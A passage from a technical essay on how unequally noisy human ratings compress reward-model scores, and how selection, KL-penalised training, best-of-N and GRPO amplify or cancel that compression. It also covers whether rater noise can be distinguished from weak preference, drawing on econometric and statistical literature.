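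The formula for a best estimate is familiar from labour economics. Edmund Phelps proposed in 1972 that employers judge applicants partly by a test score and partly by the average ability of the group they belong to. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model. The test score equals true ability plus random error, both normally distributed, and the employer's best estimate is

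expected quality = (1 − ρ) × group mean + ρ × signal,

where ρ is the reliability ratio of the test. For a rater, the signal is the impression that a response makes, and the group is the domain. The less reliable the impression, the more the rater falls back on what responses in that domain are usually like.

If each rater hedges separately, averaging over many raters removes the random error in the signal but not the pull towards the mean. Suppose responses in a domain have a mean quality of 5. If ρ is 0.8, raters give a response with a true quality of 7 an average of 6.6, and one with a true quality of 3 an average of 3.4. If ρ is 0.5, the averages are 6 and 4. The true gap of 4 shrinks to 3.2 in the first case and 2 in the second. Comparisons produce the same kind of compression, but here it comes from the raters, so a network that fits their ratings perfectly will reproduce it.

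Hedging doesn't lower a noisier domain's average score if raters know the domain's true mean. Aigner and Cain make this point about wages, where able workers from the group with the less reliable test earn less than equally able workers from the other group, but less able workers earn more, and average pay is the same. They argue that an employer who had the group mean wrong would lose money and that competition would correct the mistake, but raters face no such competition. If a rater thinks poems average 4 when they really average 5, the rater will give them an average of 4.8 if ρ is 0.8 and 4.5 if ρ is 0.5, so the same mistake lowers the average more in the noisier domain.

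Dislike of uncertainty can also lower the average. In an earlier version of their model, *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1974), Aigner and Cain assume a cautious employer who subtracts an amount proportional to the uncertainty that remains after the test, var(quality) × (1 − ρ). If the variance of quality is 4 and the employer subtracts half of this uncertainty, the discount is 0.4 when ρ is 0.8 and 1 when ρ is 0.5. Aigner and Cain doubted that such caution could explain pay gaps as large as those observed, partly because large firms can spread the risk. However, instructing raters to mark down anything they can't verify would have a similar effect on ratings and would under-reward the noisier domain as a whole.

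Statisticians distinguish classical error, in which the measurement equals the truth plus an error independent of the truth, from Berkson error, in which the truth equals the measurement plus an error independent of the measurement. The usual example of Berkson error is using a group's average as the measurement for each member. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that gave people with missing readings the average for their area, around which their true exposures varied. Classical measurements vary more than the truth and Berkson measurements vary less, as *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) notes. In a simple linear regression, classical error shrinks the slope when it is in the input but not when it is in the outcome. Berkson error has roughly the opposite effect, since it can shrink the slope when it is in the outcome but does not bias it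 when it is in the input. A hedged rating has the Berkson form because the rater's best estimate is right on average among all responses that receive it, even though it is too low for the best responses and too high for the worst.

Economic statistics provide evidence of this reversal. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, examines early estimates of US economic growth, made by government statisticians before much of the data has arrived. These estimates vary less than the revised figures, as best guesses should. When Nalewaik used stock and bond prices to predict growth, the estimated slopes were smaller for the early figures than for the revised ones, and the differences were often statistically significant. The results show that error in an outcome can shrink a slope substantially, although the statisticians did not hedge in quite the way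 a rater might.

Hedging also makes noise harder to detect. The random error in a rating is ρ times the error in the rater's impression. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1. If the errors in raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5, their ratings of a given response have a standard deviation of 0.4. Raters whose impressions are six times as noisy give ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.3, because they stay so close to the domain mean. A developer who measured disagreement would conclude that the second group was more reliable.

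### Easy cues in place of hard ones

When a quality is hard to judge, a hedging rater may guess it from other features of the response instead of falling back on the domain mean. Nalewaik proves that, for best guesses, the slope on an input is unbiased if the guesser already used that input, and shrinks only if the input contains information that the guesser lacked.

Suppose a rater values only factuality, F, but can't check it perfectly. The rater sees a signal S = F + U, where U is a random error with variance v, and also sees the length of the response, L. Factuality and length both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the rater knows that their correlation is 0.5. The best linear estimate of factuality is a × S + c × L, with weights that leave an error uncorrelated with both S and L. This gives two equations:

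- for the signal: 1 = a(1 + v) + 0.5c
- for length: 0.5 = 0.5a + c

The second gives c = 0.5(1 − a). Substituting this into the first gives

a = 0.75 / (0.75 + v).

The error U averages out over many ratings, so a reward model that can read both features learns a weight of a on factuality and c on length. The correct weights are 1 and 0.

| Error variance v | Weight on factuality | Weight on length |
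|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In the earlier example of originality and grammar, noise reduced the weight on originality but didn't change the weight on grammar. Here the noise also creates a reward for length, which the rater doesn't value. Suppose one response has above-average factuality (F = 1) and average length (L = 0), and another has average factuality (F = 0) and much greater length (L = 2). When v is 0.25, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. When v is 2.25, the scores are reversed.

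Length is a real clue to factuality in these responses, so the rater hasn't made a mistake. If the reward model used length alone, it would learn a weight of 0.5 at every level of noise, which is the true relationship and agrees with Nalewaik's theorem. The error appears when length and factuality diverge, as in a long answer full of invented facts. An overall correlation between ratings and length therefore can't be used to tell whether raters are relying on length in place of factuality.

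Some of this pattern appears in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs, mostly from language models, while another rated their overall quality. Crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals to answer (0.64 against 0.94 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 1), and factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. Raters may simply care more about refusals, but errors-in-variables theory suggests another explanation. The analysis used the first group's error marks as inputs, so if the marks for factual errors were less reliable, their estimated weight would shrink even if the raters of overall quality cared a great deal about facts.

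A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models sound confident or cautious, then compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of a subset. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the careful checks found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The rater in the derivation knows how well the cue predicts factuality, but these crowdworkers seem to have treated caution as a sign of errors when cautious answers had fewer. Real raters may therefore over-reward easy cues by more than the derivation implies. However, the experiment measured raters' judgments and didn't vary how hard the facts were to check.

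### When the reward model misreads the response

The iron law applies again if the reward model itself measures a feature inaccurately. Suppose the ratings reflect factuality perfectly, but the network's internal measure of factuality contains random error with variance v. The network then ends up with the same weights as the rater who couldn't check the facts, including 0.25 on its measure of factuality and 0.375 on length when v is 2.25. The developer can't tell from these weights alone whether the error was in the ratings or in the network's measure of factuality.

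Error in one feature can raise or lower the weight on the other. If longer answers were less factual, with a correlation of −0.5, the weight on length would be −0.375 instead. *Random measurement error*, which uses examples from heart disease, also finds that error in one of two related inputs can shrink an estimated effect, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged.

*Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups for Linear Regression* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that such feature noise can affect groups unequally even when every individual has the same amount of it. In its example, a model predicts a quantity from a noisy measurement of that quantity. The first group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The second group has half as many members, a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 1 in both groups, and the outcomes have no error. The overall variance of the true values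 is 8/3, so the fitted slope is 8/11 instead of 1. The model overestimates the first group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the second by 0.55, because it pulls predictions towards the overall mean and the smaller group's mean is further from it.

Telling the model which group each individual belongs to removes these average errors, since each group can have its own intercept. But the slope falls to 2/5, because the noise is larger relative to the differences that remain within groups. Individuals with the same true value also get different predictions depending on their group. For a true value of 3, the model predicts 1.8 on average in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

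Khani and Liang prove that when a model isn't given group membership, the difference between the groups' average errors grows with the noise and with the distance between the groups' means. They then added noise to real data on crime rates, law students and school pupils. The difference grew in every comparison except that between male and female law students, whose average grades were almost the same. When the model was given group membership, the average errors stayed near zero.

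A reward model can usually distinguish a poem from a program, so it resembles the version of Khani and Liang's model that is given group membership. If it learns from ratings on a common scale, its average score for each domain should be about right, but it will compress the differences within domains where it measures quality poorly. It may also compress two domains unequally even when the noise is equal. If Khani and Liang's model could fit a separate slope for each group, the slopes would be 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second, because members of the first group differ less from one another and the same noise hides more of those differences.

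## Theory: what selection and policy training do with unequally noisy rewards

Compression is an error in the average score, and collecting more data does not remove it. With limited data, each score also contains a random error that depends on which raters happened to judge similar responses. Selection and policy training favour high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because its error is positive. Noise can therefore cause over-rewarding as well as under-rewarding.

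### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a reward model scores 100 poems whose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score equals the true reward plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1.5. On average, the highest score is 4.5, but the poem that received it has a true reward of 1.4. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest score averages 2.8 and that poem's true reward averages 2.2.

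Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The bias arises from choosing the poem for its score, since the scoring error averages zero for a poem chosen at random.

The correction multiplies a score's distance from the mean by the reliability ratio, as employers do in Aigner and Cain's model. This ratio is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the smaller errors and 1/(1 + 2.25) = 0.31 for the larger ones. A score of 2.5 therefore corresponds to an average true value of 2.0 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

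### When noisy and precise scores compete

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov et al., 2020) analyses this problem in hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same normal distribution of true quality, but the selector's estimates have a larger error variance for one group. Emelianov et al. prove that a selector who ranks everyone by raw estimate and picks fewer than half the candidates will pick a larger fraction of the noisier group than of the other, because more of the noisier group's estimates are very high. More of them are also very low, so a selector who picks more than half the candidates will pick a smaller fraction of that group.

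If the selector knows the error variances and shrinks each estimate accordingly, both results reverse, because estimates for the noisier group stay close to the mean and few reach the top.

Suppose half the candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the other half have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the selector takes the top 5%:

| How the selector chooses | Share from the noisier half | Average true reward of those chosen |
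|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 86% | 1.19 |
| Highest raw estimates, with equal numbers from each half | 50% | 1.49 |
| Highest correctly shrunk estimates | 14% | 1.60 |

Ranking by raw estimates over-rewards the noisier half and lowers the quality of the selection. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in this model, picking the same fraction of each group always improves on raw ranking unless the selector picks exactly half the candidates, in which case the two methods give the same result. They also tested the rule on the exam grades of 384,977 applicants to Indian universities. They treated the grades as true quality and added artificial noise, with more for women in most runs. Picking equal fractions raised the average grade of those selected by up to about 30% when the selection was small and the noise very unequal. When the noise was similar for men and women, it lowered the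 average by about 2%, because more men had very high grades.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) later extended the model to groups that differ in average quality. This difference changes the share of candidates selected at which raw ranking switches from favouring the noisier group to disfavouring it. If the noisier half in the example were worse by 0.5 on average, raw ranking would favour it only when the selector took fewer than about 23% of candidates, so it would still be over-represented in the top 5%.

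An accurate second check reduces the damage. For example, a developer might use the reward model to shortlist programs and then run those programs. In the 2020 paper's simulations, which selected a final 10% of candidates, shortlisting equal fractions of each group improved quality when the shortlist held less than about a fifth of the candidates. When the shortlist held between a fifth and a half, it reduced quality by at most 2%.

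### Which reward models have already shrunk their scores

Whether selection over-rewards noisy material depends on how much the scores have already been shrunk. The 86% figure applies to a reward model trained with little regularisation on ratings from people who report their impressions directly. If the raters hedge, or if the developer tunes the regularisation separately for each domain, the scores are closer to their correctly shrunk values and the noisier domain supplies few of the winners.

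Comparisons shrink scores too, but the amount doesn't depend on how uncertain the scores are. Suppose raters compare each response n times with a reference response whose reward is 0. When the choice is close, the random error in the score (the fitted log odds) has a standard deviation of about 2/√n. If the raters' noise scale is s, the true part of the score shrinks from g to g/s, but the error stays about the same size.

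With 16 comparisons per response, the error in each score is about 0.5. If true rewards have a variance of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 for code (noise scale 1) and 0.71 for poems (noise scale 2). Poems make up 15% of the top 5% by score, whereas the best possible selection from these scores would contain 31% poems. A score of 2 corresponds to an average true reward of 1.6 for code and 2 for poems.

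In this example, training on comparisons under-rewards the best poems, while training on raw ratings would over-reward the poems with the highest scores. The calculation assumes that the reference program and the reference poem are equally good, because comparisons within a prompt don't by themselves put the two domains on a common scale.

### How the KL penalty turns gaps into probabilities

In the idealised solution for training with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of size τ, a reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by e^(gap/τ). Suppose τ is 0.5, the two responses start out equally probable, and the true gap is 2 for both poems and programs. If the reward model learns the correct gap for programs but a gap of only 1 for poems, the trained language model will write the worse program 2% of the time and the worse poem 12% of the time.

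The difference is larger when the better response starts out rare. If the worse response is initially 20 times as probable, a reward gap of 2 raises the better one to 73%, but a gap of 1 raises it only to 27%. Compressing rewards in a domain by a factor of s has the same effect as multiplying the penalty there by s, so a developer who knew that s was 2 for poems could compensate by halving τ on poems.

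*GARDO* (2025), which applies the same formula to image generators, counts a learned reward as reliable for a pair of samples if the reward ranks them correctly. The compressed reward for poems is reliable by that standard. It still leaves the language model closer to its starting point, though it doesn't cause the model to prefer bad poems.

The penalty has the opposite problem when raters are nearly unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap to fit a response that always wins. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the penalty. Small samples can produce unanimity by chance. If raters prefer a response 80% of the time, three raters will all choose it about half the time.

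Compression also slows training, because halving the reward gaps for a prompt halves the reward part of the gradient from that prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the rewards. Halving every gap quarters the variance, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.6. The bound depends on the average variance over all training prompts, so it does not show how much longer poems take than code.

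The same paper proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives likely responses nearly equal rewards can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward could work better than training on the true reward when the learned reward had a higher variance. They rescaled rewards to make different reward models comparable, but rescaling all of one model's rewards by the same factor would not help poems relative to code.

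### Best-of-N and GRPO

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so halving every gap between the candidates for a prompt doesn't change the winner. But the winner's curse remains. With the errors from the comparison example, the best of 100 programs by score has an average true reward of 2.2 and the best of 100 poems 1.8, because the gaps between poems are compressed and the same error is larger relative to them. If the candidates for one prompt differ in how hard they are to judge, selecting by raw scores based on ratings will also favour the hard ones, as in the selection model. Pessimistic best-of-N, which lowers a score according to its uncertainty, is one attempt to prevent this.

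Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero, can remove compression during training. For each prompt, the system samples a group of responses and converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Suppose four poems deserve rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward model has learned 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the advantages are the same. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note this invariance and show that only the order of the rewards matters in groups of two.

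Some variants of GRPO omit the division. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group mean, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean of the other responses, which gives the same advantages up to a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the division is the only one of these steps that changes the objective. Without it, the compressed poems have advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1 instead of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so they again get half the push. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts wouldn't cancel the compression either, because it divides poems and code by the same number.

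GRPO's division cancels compression only when all the gaps for a prompt shrink by the same proportion. Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that flips in right-or-wrong rewards still weaken the training signal after the division. The division also cannot restore an order that noise has already reversed, as in the stories judged on originality and grammar.

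The division also amplifies small differences that may be mostly error. If four poems are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, but GRPO still scales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in training language models to recommend items, where the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. If only one response in a group contains a named item, it gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. The paper calls this a worst case and reports that training could work well with an added control on length.

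*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that when rewards are right-or-wrong, dividing by their standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of eight responses, a wrong one has an advantage of −2.6 if the other seven are right, but −1 if only four are right. Bay and Yearick calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that the division raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

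In the comparison example, error makes up 20% of the variance in scores for code and 50% for poems. Without the division, the noisier poem scores also have less influence on the language model. The division gives both domains equal influence despite the difference in error, so it removes whatever protection the compression gave against the error in the poem scores.

### Thresholds and sums of rewards

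Compression can distort selection by a cut-off score even when the reward model gets each domain's average right. Suppose a developer keeps responses that score at least 1.5 above their domain's average. A program that deserves to be 2 above average passes, but an equally good poem fails because its score is compressed to 1 above. If the developer instead discards responses that score more than 1.5 below average, they keep a poem that deserves to be 2 below but discard an equally bad program.

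Developers often add a reward for quality to others, such as a reward for brevity, and compressing the quality reward can then reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the better response leads by 2 on quality but trails by 1.5 on brevity. For code, where the quality gap isn't compressed, it leads by 0.5 overall. If compression halves the quality gap for poems, the better poem trails by 0.5, and best-of-N will select the worse one. GRPO won't restore the order if it divides by the group's standard deviation only after adding the rewards.

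*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalises each dimension of the reward within a prompt before combining them. This would undo this kind of compression, but it would also amplify any dimension on which the responses barely differ. According to *MPO* (2025), a common scale is especially important in max-min methods, which try to raise whichever reward is lowest. If one reward is always lowest merely because of its scale, the others never affect training.

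### Compression as useful caution

One might reply that a language model should learn less from judgments that raters make less reliably. Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a way to stabilise training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. Compression acts like a larger penalty where raters are noisier. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly suggest that RLHF is more robust than direct preference optimization partly because reward models underfit nearly unanimous labels, which keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

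The argument is strongest when data are scarce. A developer who wants the highest expected true reward should train on the best estimate of each reward, and a best estimate shrinks when the evidence is weak. But shrinkage should depend on the available evidence, whereas compression depends only on the raters' noise scale. The table continues the comparison example and gives the factor by which to multiply a learned score to get the best estimate.

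| Comparisons per response | Code (noise scale 1) | Poems (noise scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1.72 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With 16 comparisons, the scores for poems happen to be compressed by exactly the right amount. With four, they should be compressed more. With 100, they should be compressed much less, because that many comparisons give the developer good evidence about which poems are better, even though individual raters are erratic.

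The defence also assumes that staying close to the starting model is safe. If that model usually gives the worse response, as in the example with odds of 20 to 1, a weak push leaves most of the bad behaviour in place. GRPO's division also removes the caution altogether.

Compression also has to weaken training evenly to count as caution. In the earlier story example, it reduces only the reward for originality, so the language model learns to write polished but unoriginal stories. Unanimous preferences can cause a similar distortion. If every rater notices a typo and prefers the response without it, the Bradley-Terry model assigns a very large reward gap to that trivial difference. Training then most strongly rewards the differences that raters see most easily, even if they care more about others.

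## Choice experiments and proofs: whether noise can be told apart from weak preference

If a developer knew that raters' noise scale was twice as large for poems as for code, they could double the learned gaps between poems to remove the compression. But choices depend only on the ratio g/s, so choices alone don't reveal the noise scale. Raters who pick the better poem 73% of the time may be judging a large difference with a lot of noise or a small difference with little noise. Economists and sociologists faced this problem long before reward models existed, and some of their solutions also apply to reward models.

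### Promotions, publications and residual variation

Economists use logit models, which include the Bradley-Terry model, to infer from people's choices how much they value a product's features. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed that the coefficients in such a model are multiplied by a scale factor that falls as the error variance rises. If one group of shoppers has coefficients of 2 for quality and −1 for price, and another has 1 and −0.5, the second group may have the same tastes and twice the noise scale. Swait and Louviere tested for this by fitting a model in which the groups' coefficients differ only by a common factor and checking whether it fits worse than separate models. Economists can often avoid the problem by reporting ratios of coefficients, because the noise scale cancels. In this example, both groups would pay two units of price for one unit of quality.

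Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, gave sociologists a similar warning. The example used a logit model to predict whether 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had been assistant professors at American universities would be promoted in a given year. Each additional published article raised the log odds of promotion by 0.0737 for men and 0.0340 for women, which raised the odds by about 8% and 3.5%, so men seemed to get about twice as much credit for their work.

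The logit model assumes that an unobserved propensity for promotion depends on the measured factors and on residual variation, which is everything the model leaves out. Each fitted coefficient equals the true effect divided by σ, the size of the residual variation. Allison suggested that unmeasured factors may have mattered more in women's careers at the time. This would make σ larger for women and shrink all of their coefficients by the same factor. All five were smaller than the men's, but the women's-to-men's ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.86.

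To adjust for this, Allison assumed that the true effects were the same for both sexes and let only σ differ. In the best fit, σ was 26% lower for men than for women. This model did not fit significantly worse than one with separate coefficients for men and women (p = 0.13), so unequal residual variation could account for the whole pattern. Allison then let the effect of articles differ as well, and the estimates were 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women. The difference was no longer significant at the 5% level, but it had shrunk only from 0.040 to 0.031, with a standard error of about 0.017 before and after the adjustment. This is therefore weak evidence that men and women got equal credit, and Allison warned against drawing any substantive conclusions from the example.

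Allison acknowledged that the adjustment also cannot distinguish uniformly smaller effects from greater residual variation. If every true effect were 40% smaller for women, the method would attribute the whole difference to residual variation, however large the sample.

Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argued that the method can have serious problems and that researchers should not use it routinely. Williams showed that it belongs to a larger class, heterogeneous choice models, in which

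log odds = βx / exp(γz).

Here x stands for the factors that affect the outcome and z for those that affect the noise. A Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale for each domain has this form if x is the difference between two responses' features and z is the domain. The larger class allows several sources of noise and outcomes with more than two levels.

In the handout *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, last revised in 2024, Williams reanalysed the biochemist data and found two other explanations for the results. One was that each additional article counted for less than the one before. When the model allowed for this, the difference between men and women in the effect of articles fell from 0.038 to 0.005. A reward model that gets the shape of a relationship wrong could likewise make noise look unequal.

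The other explanation came from software that Robert Hauser and Megan Andrew had written to study how family background affects progress through school. Their model allows a group of effects to weaken by the same proportion from one stage of schooling to the next. When Williams ran it on the biochemist data, it gave the same estimate of −0.26 and the same fit as Allison's model. Under Hauser and Andrew's model, the estimate means that every measured factor had a 26% weaker effect for women, while under Allison's it means that the effects were equal and σ was 35% larger for women. Both models give every biochemist the same probability of promotion, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

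Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply that most researchers don't need to choose between such descriptions. The ambiguity concerns the unobserved propensity, but researchers can directly compare the observed promotion rates of men and women. Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that had two-valued outcomes and cited this literature, and judged that an underlying variable could be of interest in only 17% of them.

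A reward model used for reinforcement learning belongs to the minority of cases where the unobserved variable can be the real target. Kuha and Mills include utility in economic models of choice among these cases, and a reward is a utility of this kind. The compressed gap of 1 correctly gives 73%, which is enough for a developer who only wants to predict which poem a rater will choose, but one who trains a language model on the gap needs to know whether the poems really differ by 1 or by 2.

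The residual variation in a logit model can include the effects of omitted inputs as well as rater noise. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients between Models and Across Groups* (Williams, 2012) gives an example with 500 artificial cases and two uncorrelated inputs. The coefficient on the first input was 0.74 when the model left out the second and 1.79 when it included both. In ordinary linear regression, leaving out an uncorrelated input would not have changed the coefficient. Similarly, if raters respond to wit in a poem and the reward model cannot detect wit, it will treat their choices as partly random, and the reward gaps it learns from other features will shrink. This can happen even if every rater would make the same choices again.

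### Attempts to separate scale from taste

Economists later tried to estimate a noise scale for each person along with that person's tastes. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) proposed a model with a personal scale factor that multiplies all of a person's tastes. In all ten choice experiments they examined, a model with this factor fit better than the models without it by two standard measures. The factor accounted for more of the improvement in fit for choices about medical procedures and mobile phones than for choices about pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues suggested tentatively that differences in scale between people matter more when the options are complex.

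The experiments cannot establish this. As Fiebig and colleagues themselves point out, a person with half the scale factor makes the same choices as one who cares half as much about everything. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that attempts to separate random differences in scale from differences in taste are misguided. If α is a person's scale factor and β is a vector of their tastes, choices reveal only the product

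θ = α × β.

Any two combinations of α and β that give the same distribution of θ fit equally well. Hess and Rose argue that the scale models fit better because their distribution for θ is more flexible.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, add that the estimated scale factor includes the effect of anything that makes the strengths of different tastes correlate. For example, buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. They may be more consistent than other buyers, or they may care more about money. Raters whose preferences are all unusually strong could look unusually precise for the same reason.

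A scale factor can also hide a real difference in tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 datasets in which one group had consistent preferences and the other chose at random. They found that an analyst who allowed the groups to differ in scale could wrongly conclude that both groups had the same preferences. Random choices produce coefficients close to zero, which fit any set of preferences multiplied by a very small scale factor. A developer should therefore be careful about treating very erratic raters as noisy members of the majority, since their choices give little evidence of what they prefer.

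### Proofs for reward models

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the ambiguity by fixing the noise scale in advance. A Gaussian reward model tries to learn it. For each response, it predicts a mean reward r and a noise scale s, and it assumes that raters' impressions of the response follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

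where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every r and every s by the same positive constant changes no preference probability. The constant multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. If two poems have rewards of 3 and 1 and noise scales of 1, raters prefer the first 92% of the time. If the rewards are 6 and 2 and the noise scales are 2, they still prefer it 92% of the time.

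Multiplying all rewards and noise scales in the dataset by a single constant would do no harm. But if raters compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, each domain could have a different constant. Doubling the rewards and noise scales of the poems and leaving those of the programs alone doesn't change the probability of any choice in the data. Since most comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, every prompt could in principle have its own constant.

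Xing proves a stronger result for noise that can differ from pair to pair. In Xing's model,

log odds of choosing A over B = d + b × (v(A) − v(B)),

where v is the reward, b is the inverse of the noise scale for that pair, and d is the fixed term for raters' habits. Suppose first that there are no such habits, so d = 0. A developer can then pick any rewards that put each pair in the order the majority chose, and make them fit perfectly by setting

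b = log odds / (v(A) − v(B)).

The table does this for three poems with two different sets of rewards.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Noise scale if rewards are 2, 1, 0 | Noise scale if rewards are 10, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first set of rewards makes A slightly better than B, and the second makes A far better. Both predict the raters' choices exactly, so collecting more choices or training a larger network can't show which is right. A developer might prefer the first because it needs only one noise scale, but that reason rests on an assumption about raters, not on the data.

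If habits can also differ from pair to pair, the choices do not even determine the order of the rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C would fit the choices if b were 1 and a habit added 2 to the log odds of choosing A over B, with similar habits for the other pairs.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Raters may split evenly over two medical answers because they are equally good, or because one contains a dangerous error that few people would notice. The Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap near zero in both cases, although the hidden difference matters much more for safety.

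The proof describes a worst case because it makes the extreme assumption that every pair has its own, unrelated noise scale. Choices can reveal a good deal about the noise if it depends only on the rater, but much less if it depends on the domain.

### Raters who judge the same items

Suppose several raters judge the same pairs and share the same true rewards, but each has their own noise scale. On a pair with a true gap of g, the log odds are g/s₁ for the first rater and g/s₂ for the second. Dividing one by the other gives

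(g/s₁) / (g/s₂) = s₂/s₁.

The ratio is the same for every pair because the unknown gap cancels. The raters' relative noise is therefore identifiable, meaning unlimited data of this kind would determine it. The table gives an example, with the chance of choosing the first response in brackets.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| Second pair | 1 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 2 (88%) |
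| Third pair | 3 (95%) | 1.5 (82%) | −1 (27%) |

Rater 2's log odds are half of rater 1's on every pair, as they would be if rater 2 were twice as noisy. Rater 3's log odds are half of rater 1's on the first pair, twice rater 1's on the second and negative on the third. A larger noise scale moves choice probabilities towards 50% but never past it, so rater 3 seems to have different preferences from rater 1.

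A ratio that varies from pair to pair doesn't prove that tastes differ. For example, randomly flipping 10% of a rater's labels would divide their log odds by 1.4 on a pair with a true gap of 2 and by almost 2 on a pair with a true gap of 4. A rater who has trouble judging originality and a rater who doesn't care about it will both have unusually small log odds on pairs that differ in originality.

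A constant ratio could mean either that rater 2 is noisier than rater 1 or that rater 2 cares half as much about everything. Hess and Train found the same problem in the scale models. The second possibility is less of a worry if the developer asks raters to apply a shared standard, such as factual accuracy, than if it asks them to report what they enjoyed.

Asking the same rater to judge a pair again doesn't separate noise from weak preference either. If a rater chooses A with probability P each time and doesn't remember the first choice, the chance of giving the same answer twice is P² + (1 − P)². When P is 73%, this is 61%, whether the gap and the noise scale are both 1 or both 2. Repeated judgments do separate random error from stable differences between raters. If 73% of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B, A would still get 73% of the pooled choices, but each rater would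 give the same answer every time.

A rater rarely judges the same pair often enough for a developer to estimate the log odds from that pair alone. The developer has to pool many pairs and estimate how closely each rater's choices follow rewards learned from all raters, as in the rater-specific model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*.

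### Domains with separate items

Poems and programs have no pairs in common, so the unknown gaps don't cancel. If raters pick the better of two poems 88% of the time, the gap could be 2 with a noise scale of 1, or 4 with a noise scale of 2. More comparisons between poems or between programs would make the estimated percentages more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Using the same raters in both domains doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each rater's noise scale is a × b, where a depends on the rater and b on the domain. The log odds for a pair are then

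g / (a × b).

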